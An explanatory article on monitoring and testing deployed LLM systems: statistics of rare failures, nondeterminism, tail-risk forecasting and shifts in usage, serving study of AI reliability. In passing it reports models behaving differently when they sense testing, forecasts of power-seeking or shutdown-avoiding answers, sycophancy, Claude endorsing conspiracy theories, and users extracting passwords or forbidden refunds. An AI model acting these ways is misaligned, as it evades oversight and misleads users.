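# Testing deployed LLM systems as usage grows, and keeping them within user expectations and an organisation's risk tolerance

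## What a deployed LLM system is and why passing tests at launch is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text with words likely to follow. People usually use one as part of an LLM system, which is a language model together with its system prompt, guardrails, tools, memory and surrounding software. ChatGPT and an online shop's support bot are both examples. The operator is the organisation that runs the system for its users, whether it built the model or rents it from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

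Operators test a system before they open it to the public. It can still fail more often later because it receives more requests, different people use it for different things, or somebody changes it. So operators keep testing after launch, and they need to decide how many failures of each kind they can tolerate.

### One request, from message to log

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant can look up customers, check refund eligibility, issue credits, and escalate to a human. These are the same tools that the example support agent has in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026).

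The message first goes through a guardrail, a part of the system meant to prevent unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. This guardrail is an input check that uses a classifier, a small model that scores each message for abuse or attempts to override the assistant's instructions.

If the message passes, ordinary software assembles what the model will receive. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, scope and policy. It adds the conversation so far, anything the system has kept in memory about this customer, and a list of the available tools. It also does retrieval, which means searching the shop's documents and records and adding what looks relevant, in this case the refund policy and the account history. The customer's sentence may be a small part of the result, and the model receives different input from two customers who type the same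 words.

The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a lookup of order A173. The surrounding software runs the call, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This can repeat several times. A permission limit, another guardrail, might hold any refund above a set amount until a staff member approves it. Once the model writes its reply, an output check scans it, perhaps for other customers' personal data, before the customer sees it.

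The system should log all of this. Hydari and Iqbal want logs to include the assembled input, the model's output, each tool call and its result, retries and guardrail decisions, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses the refund. The document store may hold last year's policy, the order lookup may have timed out, or the model may have misapplied a policy that was in its input. Each fault needs a different fix, but the customer sees the same refusal.

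A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated standard for the system. That refusal counts as a failure because it breaks the refund policy. A grader, which can be a person or another model, follows written criteria to label outputs as failures or not. Traffic means the requests a deployed system receives, with their mix of users, topics, languages and lengths. The failure rate is the share of those requests (or of conversations, where stated) that end in a given failure, so an assistant has a separate rate for each kind of failure. Wrong refunds may be fairly common and leaked addresses very rare, and an average of the two rates would not be useful.

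### What launch tests show

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time. The first was offline evaluation, which tests a model on a prepared set of prompts, outside live use. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Staff also talked to each model to get a feel for it. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and for the most advanced models they included red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The last check was a small A/B test, in which some users randomly get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

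*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an offline evaluation for customer service that researchers still use. A language model plays the customer, the assistant works with tools and a written policy, and a script compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. This design is sensible because it scores what the assistant did rather than how well it talked. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. The answer key can also be wrong. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

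Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible and roughly how hard an attacker must work to cause it, but it cannot give the failure rate among ordinary customers, because red-teamers do not choose prompts to resemble theirs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make the same criticism of pre-release testing in general. They add that test suites are often too narrow to cover the uses that trigger misbehaviour, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

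Those weaknesses already exist on launch day. Even a flawless test's results stay valid only if the traffic, the system and the standard for passing all remain as they were when the operator ran it.

**The traffic grows or changes.** Even if the failure rate stays constant, more requests mean more failures. The mix of requests also changes. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before and had not made a primary focus. Such change is usually called drift, a term that covers changes over time in either the traffic or the system's behaviour. The two need separate names because either can happen without the other. Williams and colleagues found that rates of the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They do not attribute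 this to traffic alone, since OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods.

**Somebody changes the system.** OpenAI released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after launch, including one in April 2025 that it withdrew within days because it flattered users. An operator that rents its model has less control over such changes, because the provider can update the model or the servers it runs on. Other changes don't involve the model, such as a new system prompt, a migrated order database, or a tool that returns dates in another format. One precaution is replay, which means giving past conversations to a new version of the system to see how it would have answered.

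**Users or the organisation come to expect something else.** If the shop cuts its refund window from 60 days to 30, some answers that used to be correct become wrong, even though the model and the customers haven't changed. OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress, but after the April 2025 update it committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

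A standard reflects a judgement about risk. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. The shop might accept some clumsy replies in exchange for quick service, but almost no risk to customers' data. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies this appetite to one system or one kind of failure, such as one wrongly granted refund per thousand refund requests. A launch test can compare the system with the limit in force that day, but the result no longer applies if the limit changes.

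### Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose now that nothing changes at all. The assistant can still pass a test on Monday and fail the identical test on Tuesday.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

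*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 64% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlikely draw can change everything after it. In a chat this may only alter the phrasing, but in the support assistant it can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human.

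Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software take the highest-scoring token every time. Outputs can still vary between runs, although many test suites assume they won't. Horace He and colleagues at the AI laboratory Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

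The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in these calculations to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see and a tester renting the model usually cannot control. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster version of their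 rewrite.

Different wording is often harmless, so counting distinct answers overstates the problem. Operators need to know whether the outcome changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. One of their two task sets was a corrected part of τ-bench. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Average consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, although accuracy rose considerably over the period. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

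The customer-service half of that study rests on 26 tasks, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but other work supports the same conclusion. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task and 0.10 on a later run of the same task. An overall score can hide this variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that two runs of the same web-browsing agent can have nearly equal success rates but differ in which tasks succeeded.

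A single pass, then, shows that the system can do the task. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task only if the system succeeds in all of *k* attempts. At the time, GPT-4o solved under half of the tasks in one attempt, and under a quarter of the retail tasks in all of eight attempts. Those scores are long out of date, but the measure remains useful. Checking whether a new version is slightly better can take many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a set of 500 programming tasks, it takes about 9 full runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

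An operator can tolerate more inconsistency when a person reviews the system's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants, whose suggestions a programmer reviews, with customer-service bots, whose output is usually the final action. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be a good helper and still be unfit to issue refunds without review.

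### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest official account of monitoring after launch is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025, and sorted excerpts from the workshops and papers by theme.

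Rao and colleagues give three reasons to monitor a system after deployment. Operators need to confirm that it works reliably under real conditions. They also need to catch unforeseen outputs, which can come from the randomness just described or from changing inputs. Finally, they need to notice unexpected consequences when people use the system in new or changing settings. The report divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the imaginary shop.

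| Category | What NIST would have the operator ask | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do refunds follow the current policy? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do order lookups time out at busy hours? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand why they got a refusal? |
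| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a customer talk it into a forbidden refund? |
| Compliance | Does it meet laws and directives? | Does it handle personal data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Hardly visible in one shop; a real question for ChatGPT |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A forbidden refund is a security matter if a fraudster obtained it and a functionality one if the model simply made a mistake, and the log may not show which happened.

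Their main finding is that validated methods, best practices and even common terms are "nascent". Participants reported a lack of trusted standards to monitor against, and too few reliable correct answers to compare live outputs with. Some were unsure what to measure. The difficulty with functionality seemed to be how to measure it, while with compliance it was more often knowing what to look for. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the report suggests this may be because researchers have neglected them.

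Rao and colleagues recorded, in near-verbatim notes, practitioners' views on what they found hard in the spring of 2025. They tested no monitoring methods, so their report does not show which methods work or how well. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presented it as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates. That November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants about incidents with advanced AI, listed monitoring and evidence collection among the work still to be done.

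## More requests: how rare failures appear as volume grows

Suppose the shop's assistant sends a refund to the wrong account once in a million requests, and this rate never changes. The number of wrong refunds then depends only on how many requests arrive.

### Counting failures at a constant rate

Let *p* be the probability that a request ends in the failure, and *n* the number of requests. The expected number of failures is *np*. Each request goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If requests are independent, all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

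1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*). With *p* at one in a million:

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A launch test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss this failure. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would wait 1,000 days, on average, for its first case. At the same failure rate, an assistant with 10 million requests a day would produce about ten cases every day. If traffic grows tenfold, the operator has to cut the failure rate to a tenth to keep the daily number of cases steady.

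Even when the expected count is one, there may be no failures, as the third row shows. Counts also vary by chance. If a system averages ten failures a day, the daily count will be between 4 and 17 on about 97% of days, so a jump from 7 failures to 14 does not necessarily mean the system has become worse.

### What a clean test rules out

An operator usually doesn't know *p* and has only a test result. Suppose *n* tests produce no failures. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

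(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since log(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the assistant with 10 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day, though the true rate may be far lower.

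Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to eight public test suites, most of them for safety. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time, and a model that does so for one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Keeping the chance of such a false pass below 5% takes 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in 100, 2,995 for one in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first of these rates but not the other two.

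Kaur still sees value in safety tests. For failures as common as 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is good evidence, and in Kaur's calculation it even outweighs a single observed failure. Kaur recommends publishing the limit (here 0.57%, or one in 174) instead of only reporting that no harmful outputs appeared.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a limit. The standard error of a measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value therefore takes roughly 10 million samples. Only 300,000 tests, all without a failure, would be enough to show that the rate is probably no higher than one in 100,000.

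All of this assumes that tests are independent and resemble live requests, but real test sets often fall short of both assumptions. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and if one variant passes, the others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. This approximate correction raises the limit from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

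Making test prompts resemble live requests is harder. Kaur compared the wording of two public suites of safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Unless the operator has reason to think that the system fails at similar rates on test prompts and live requests, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the live failure rate.

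### Some requests fail far more often than others

Using a single *p* for all requests is convenient but inaccurate. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by swapping names and numbers. For each of the three models they tested, one value accounted for more than 80% of the errors on at least one problem. On a problem about juggling balls, for instance, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

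Because models can sample their output at random, repeating a request can also expose rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An innocuous rewording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19% on Phi-4.

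A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic.

The formulas above still hold if *p* now stands for the average elicitation probability over all traffic and each test is a fresh random draw from that traffic. Running 100 queries 30 times each doesn't count as 3,000 such tests, because it covers only 100 queries. It does show how close each query comes to producing a failure, which can be used in a forecast.

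Jones and colleagues define three measures for *n* queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts queries that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Two imaginary assistants, each with 10,000 queries, show how much these measures can differ.

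| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | One query at 0.5, the rest at one in a million | Every query at one in 10,000 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.1) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | About 50% | 63% |

Assistant B is more likely than Assistant A to fail at least once, even though A has one bad query that somebody could find and fix and B has none. Jones and colleagues found cases like B in their experiments, where the aggregate risk was high although no single query had a high elicitation probability.

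### Forecasting the worst query from the ten riskiest

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict these measures for a large deployment from a small test, even a test in which nothing went wrong. Their Gumbel-tail method starts by turning each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, one in 1,000 scores −1.93, and one half scores 0.37.

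Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest of many independent draws tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three families of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel family. If the scores belong there, then for high scores the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

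The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues support choosing Gumbel by analogy with how language models' errors shrink as training grows, and by the fit to their data. They don't prove that scores must behave this way.

They fit the line by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Each point also needs an estimate of *S*. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out from one of the original figures that this estimate is *i*/(*m* + 1) for the *i*-th highest of *m* scores. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points therefore run from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

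The forecast extends the line. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* reaches, so that *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*. Substituting this into the line gives

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper has a minus sign before *b* in the last line, which does not follow from the line above. Schwarzer and Niekum use the correct form.

A made-up example shows the size of the difference. Suppose 1,000 test queries give a line on which the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. Asking each query once would probably have turned up no failures. The line has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.51. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q* = −(11.51 − 19.51)/(−5.68) = −1.41. Converting back with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)) gives a worst-query risk of about 1.7%. The printed formula would give 99.6%. Errors like that would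 have ruined the published results, so the sign is most likely a misprint.

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor (two thirds in this example), so Jones and colleagues call the relationship a power law. They use the same line to estimate the other two measures. Behaviour frequency is the value of *S* at the threshold's score. For aggregate risk, they draw random elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for rare ones.

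### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each query, they computed the probability that the model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the forecast with the actual maximum.

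The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72%. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses involved probabilities so small that the difference hardly mattered, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. For 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

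In their introduction, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, repeats this figure. It applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% figure is the better guide for someone with a smaller test because it comes from the main results, which include test sets of only 100 queries.

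The other measures gave similar results. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In an experiment closer to the choices operators make, researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick an answer that sought power or avoided shutdown under the prompt most likely to produce one. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

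### Measuring elicitation probabilities

The forecast is accurate only if its input probabilities are. Angell and colleagues criticise the use of one fixed sentence as a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues knew this and ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 100 samples cannot measure probabilities much below 1%, which leaves less room for large errors.

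Sampling until a one-in-a-million answer turns up is impractical, and much of the later work tries to avoid it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000.

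An operator that rents its model cannot do this, because the method requires access to the model's weights. The evidence on forecasting is also weaker than the evidence on measurement. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted worst-case risk on unseen queries, but they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% as the test and 70% as the deployment. The deployment was therefore only about 2.3 times the size of the test, and most requests probably had wordings in both.

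Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to inputs. They oversample the numbers most likely to cause failures and correct for this afterwards, which cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. On one maths problem, they found that two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test would have missed.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare events in models that can only be reached through a provider. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of a sample, generates new prompts close to those, and finds the worst tenth again. Multiplying the shares gives the estimate, so three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The paper uses the method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively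 long outputs, with as few as 200 evaluations.

Their prompts, however, are strings of tokens assembled from another model's vocabulary, unlike anything a customer would write. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. An operator could use them to compare two models, but not to predict how many failures will occur the next day. Forecasts by replay start from realistic conversations but can't estimate failure rates precisely when failures are very rare.

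### Where the straight line breaks

The Claude models in the original study are out of date. The formulas for counting failures don't depend on the model, but the straightness of the tail and the size of the errors might. The most direct later test is by Schwarzer and Niekum, who took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

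This record is much worse than underestimating a third of the time. The queries may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries for a substance from a single instruction, so they were probably more uniform than the queries the public types.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes, one of which is noise. Even if the tail is straight, a line fitted to ten random points varies from sample to sample. On average this noise pushes the forecast too high, because the method treats the top few scores as somewhat more common than they usually are. This is consistent with the original results, where overestimates outnumbered underestimates. Using more points steadies the line, but it also brings in more ordinary queries, which may not lie on it.

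Curvature is another cause. If the highest scores climb faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low, and the curvature may not be visible in the ten points.

The most serious problem for an operator is a kind of request that the test set lacks. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's requests include a forwarded email thread that the customer has pasted in, and the assistant handles these badly. The formula from the start of this section gives a 37% chance that a random test set of 1,000 contains no such request, while 90,000 live requests would contain about 90. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the other requests. A better curve would not help, because the test holds no information about the missing kind.

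So far we have assumed, as Jones and colleagues do throughout, that test and live queries come from the same source. But they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a system. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a mismatch using a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment prompts from the other kinds.

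These problems get worse the further a forecast extends beyond the test. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and suggest that reaching billions of queries requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means a million times as many chances for an unfamiliar kind of request to appear. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale.

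Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model until its riskiest scores fall on a line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and, with a gentler version of the training, by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and an operator that rents its model usually can't train it this way.

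An operator can, however, check the method on its own logs before relying on it. If the shop can estimate elicitation probabilities for 100,000 past requests, it can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the worst of the other 99,000, and see how far off the forecast was. Repeating this with other random samples shows how much the forecast depends on which ten points were used to fit the line. Fitting the line to January's requests and forecasting the worst of June's is a harder test, because it includes any changes between those months. If the forecast is alarming, the shop can start by fixing the ten riskiest requests. A reassuring forecast deserves less trust, because the forecast would also be reassuring if the sample were missing a risky kind of request.

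## Different users and uses: how the failure rate itself moves

The calculations so far kept the failure rate constant while traffic grew. But a larger audience usually asks for different things, and some kinds of request fail much more often than others. The overall failure rate can therefore rise or fall even if the system doesn't change.

### Splitting a change into mix and rates

Divide the traffic into groups, for example by topic, language or type of user. If *w*ₖ is the share of traffic in group *k* and *r*ₖ is that group's failure rate, the overall rate is

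*R* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Imagine an assistant that people use for only two things, coding and relationship advice.

| | Share: coding / relationships | Failure rate: coding / relationships | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% / 5% | 0.5% / 8% | 0.875% |
| Users change | 80% / 20% | 0.5% / 8% | 2.0% |
| Users change and an update helps | 80% / 20% | 0.4% / 6% | 1.52% |

The model in the second row is the same as at launch, but the overall failure rate has more than doubled. If traffic also grew tenfold, from 100,000 to a million conversations a day, daily failures would grow about 23-fold, from 875 to 20,000.

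In the third row the assistant is better at both tasks than it was at launch, and the overall rate is still higher. An operator that watched only *R* might blame the update and withdraw it. It can avoid this mistake by splitting the change from *R* to the new rate *R*′:

*R*′ − *R* = Σₖ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ)(*r*ₖ + *r*′ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ)(*w*ₖ + *w*′ₖ)/2

The first sum is the change due to the mix, and the second is the change due to rates within groups. Between launch and the third row, the failure rate rises by 0.983 percentage points because of the mix and falls by 0.338 because of the rates within groups, a net rise of 0.645. The formula uses averages as a compromise, because the estimated effect of the update depends on which mix supplies the weights. The reduction is only 0.195 points with the launch mix and 0.48 with the later mix.

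A simpler check is to apply each period's failure rates to the same reference mix. With the launch mix, the updated assistant would fail 0.68% of the time, down from 0.875%, so the improvement is visible.

Both methods depend on how the operator defines the groups. "Relationship advice" might include birthday messages, which rarely go wrong, and accusations against a partner, which often do. If accusations become more common, an operator with two groups will see the failure rate rise within relationship advice, while one with finer groups will see that accusations make up a larger share of use. A rise within a group is therefore weak evidence that the model has got worse.

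### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

The invented rates above are close to real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It examined how often a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that aren't really their own (value judgement distortion) or act against their values (action distortion).

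A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. The researchers worked from the ratings and from model-written summaries of clusters of similar conversations, without reading the conversations themselves.

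Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers chose for illustration, that would be 76,000 a day.

Rates differed greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. (These percentages include moderate ratings and all three kinds of distortion, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%.)

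The word "potential" matters here because a transcript rarely reveals whether the user's beliefs or actions suffered. The paper compares the situation to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control their patients' access to prescription drugs and much of what they understand about their illness, and could abuse that control, but most don't. Likewise, somebody who has an assistant write a difficult message to a partner may get exactly the message they wanted.

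Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it they regretted doing so, while others ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. The graders found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following advice don't return to the chat to report it. Grading errors could also make the rates too high. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points.

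The grader's agreement with human raters is hard to judge from the published summary. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this count includes mild cases rated as moderate, and errors of that size are enough to change the 8% figure. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The exact percentages may be wrong because of these two problems, but the large gap between relationships and software seems likely to be real.

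### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They classified more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

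Part of this increase came from a change in topics, since each of the six riskiest topics made up a growing share of the rated conversations. But the rates within those topics also rose, so the researchers conclude that the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued for several months, and a new model alone should produce a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability, such as personal crises and isolation, also became more common. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations and think several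 probably contributed.

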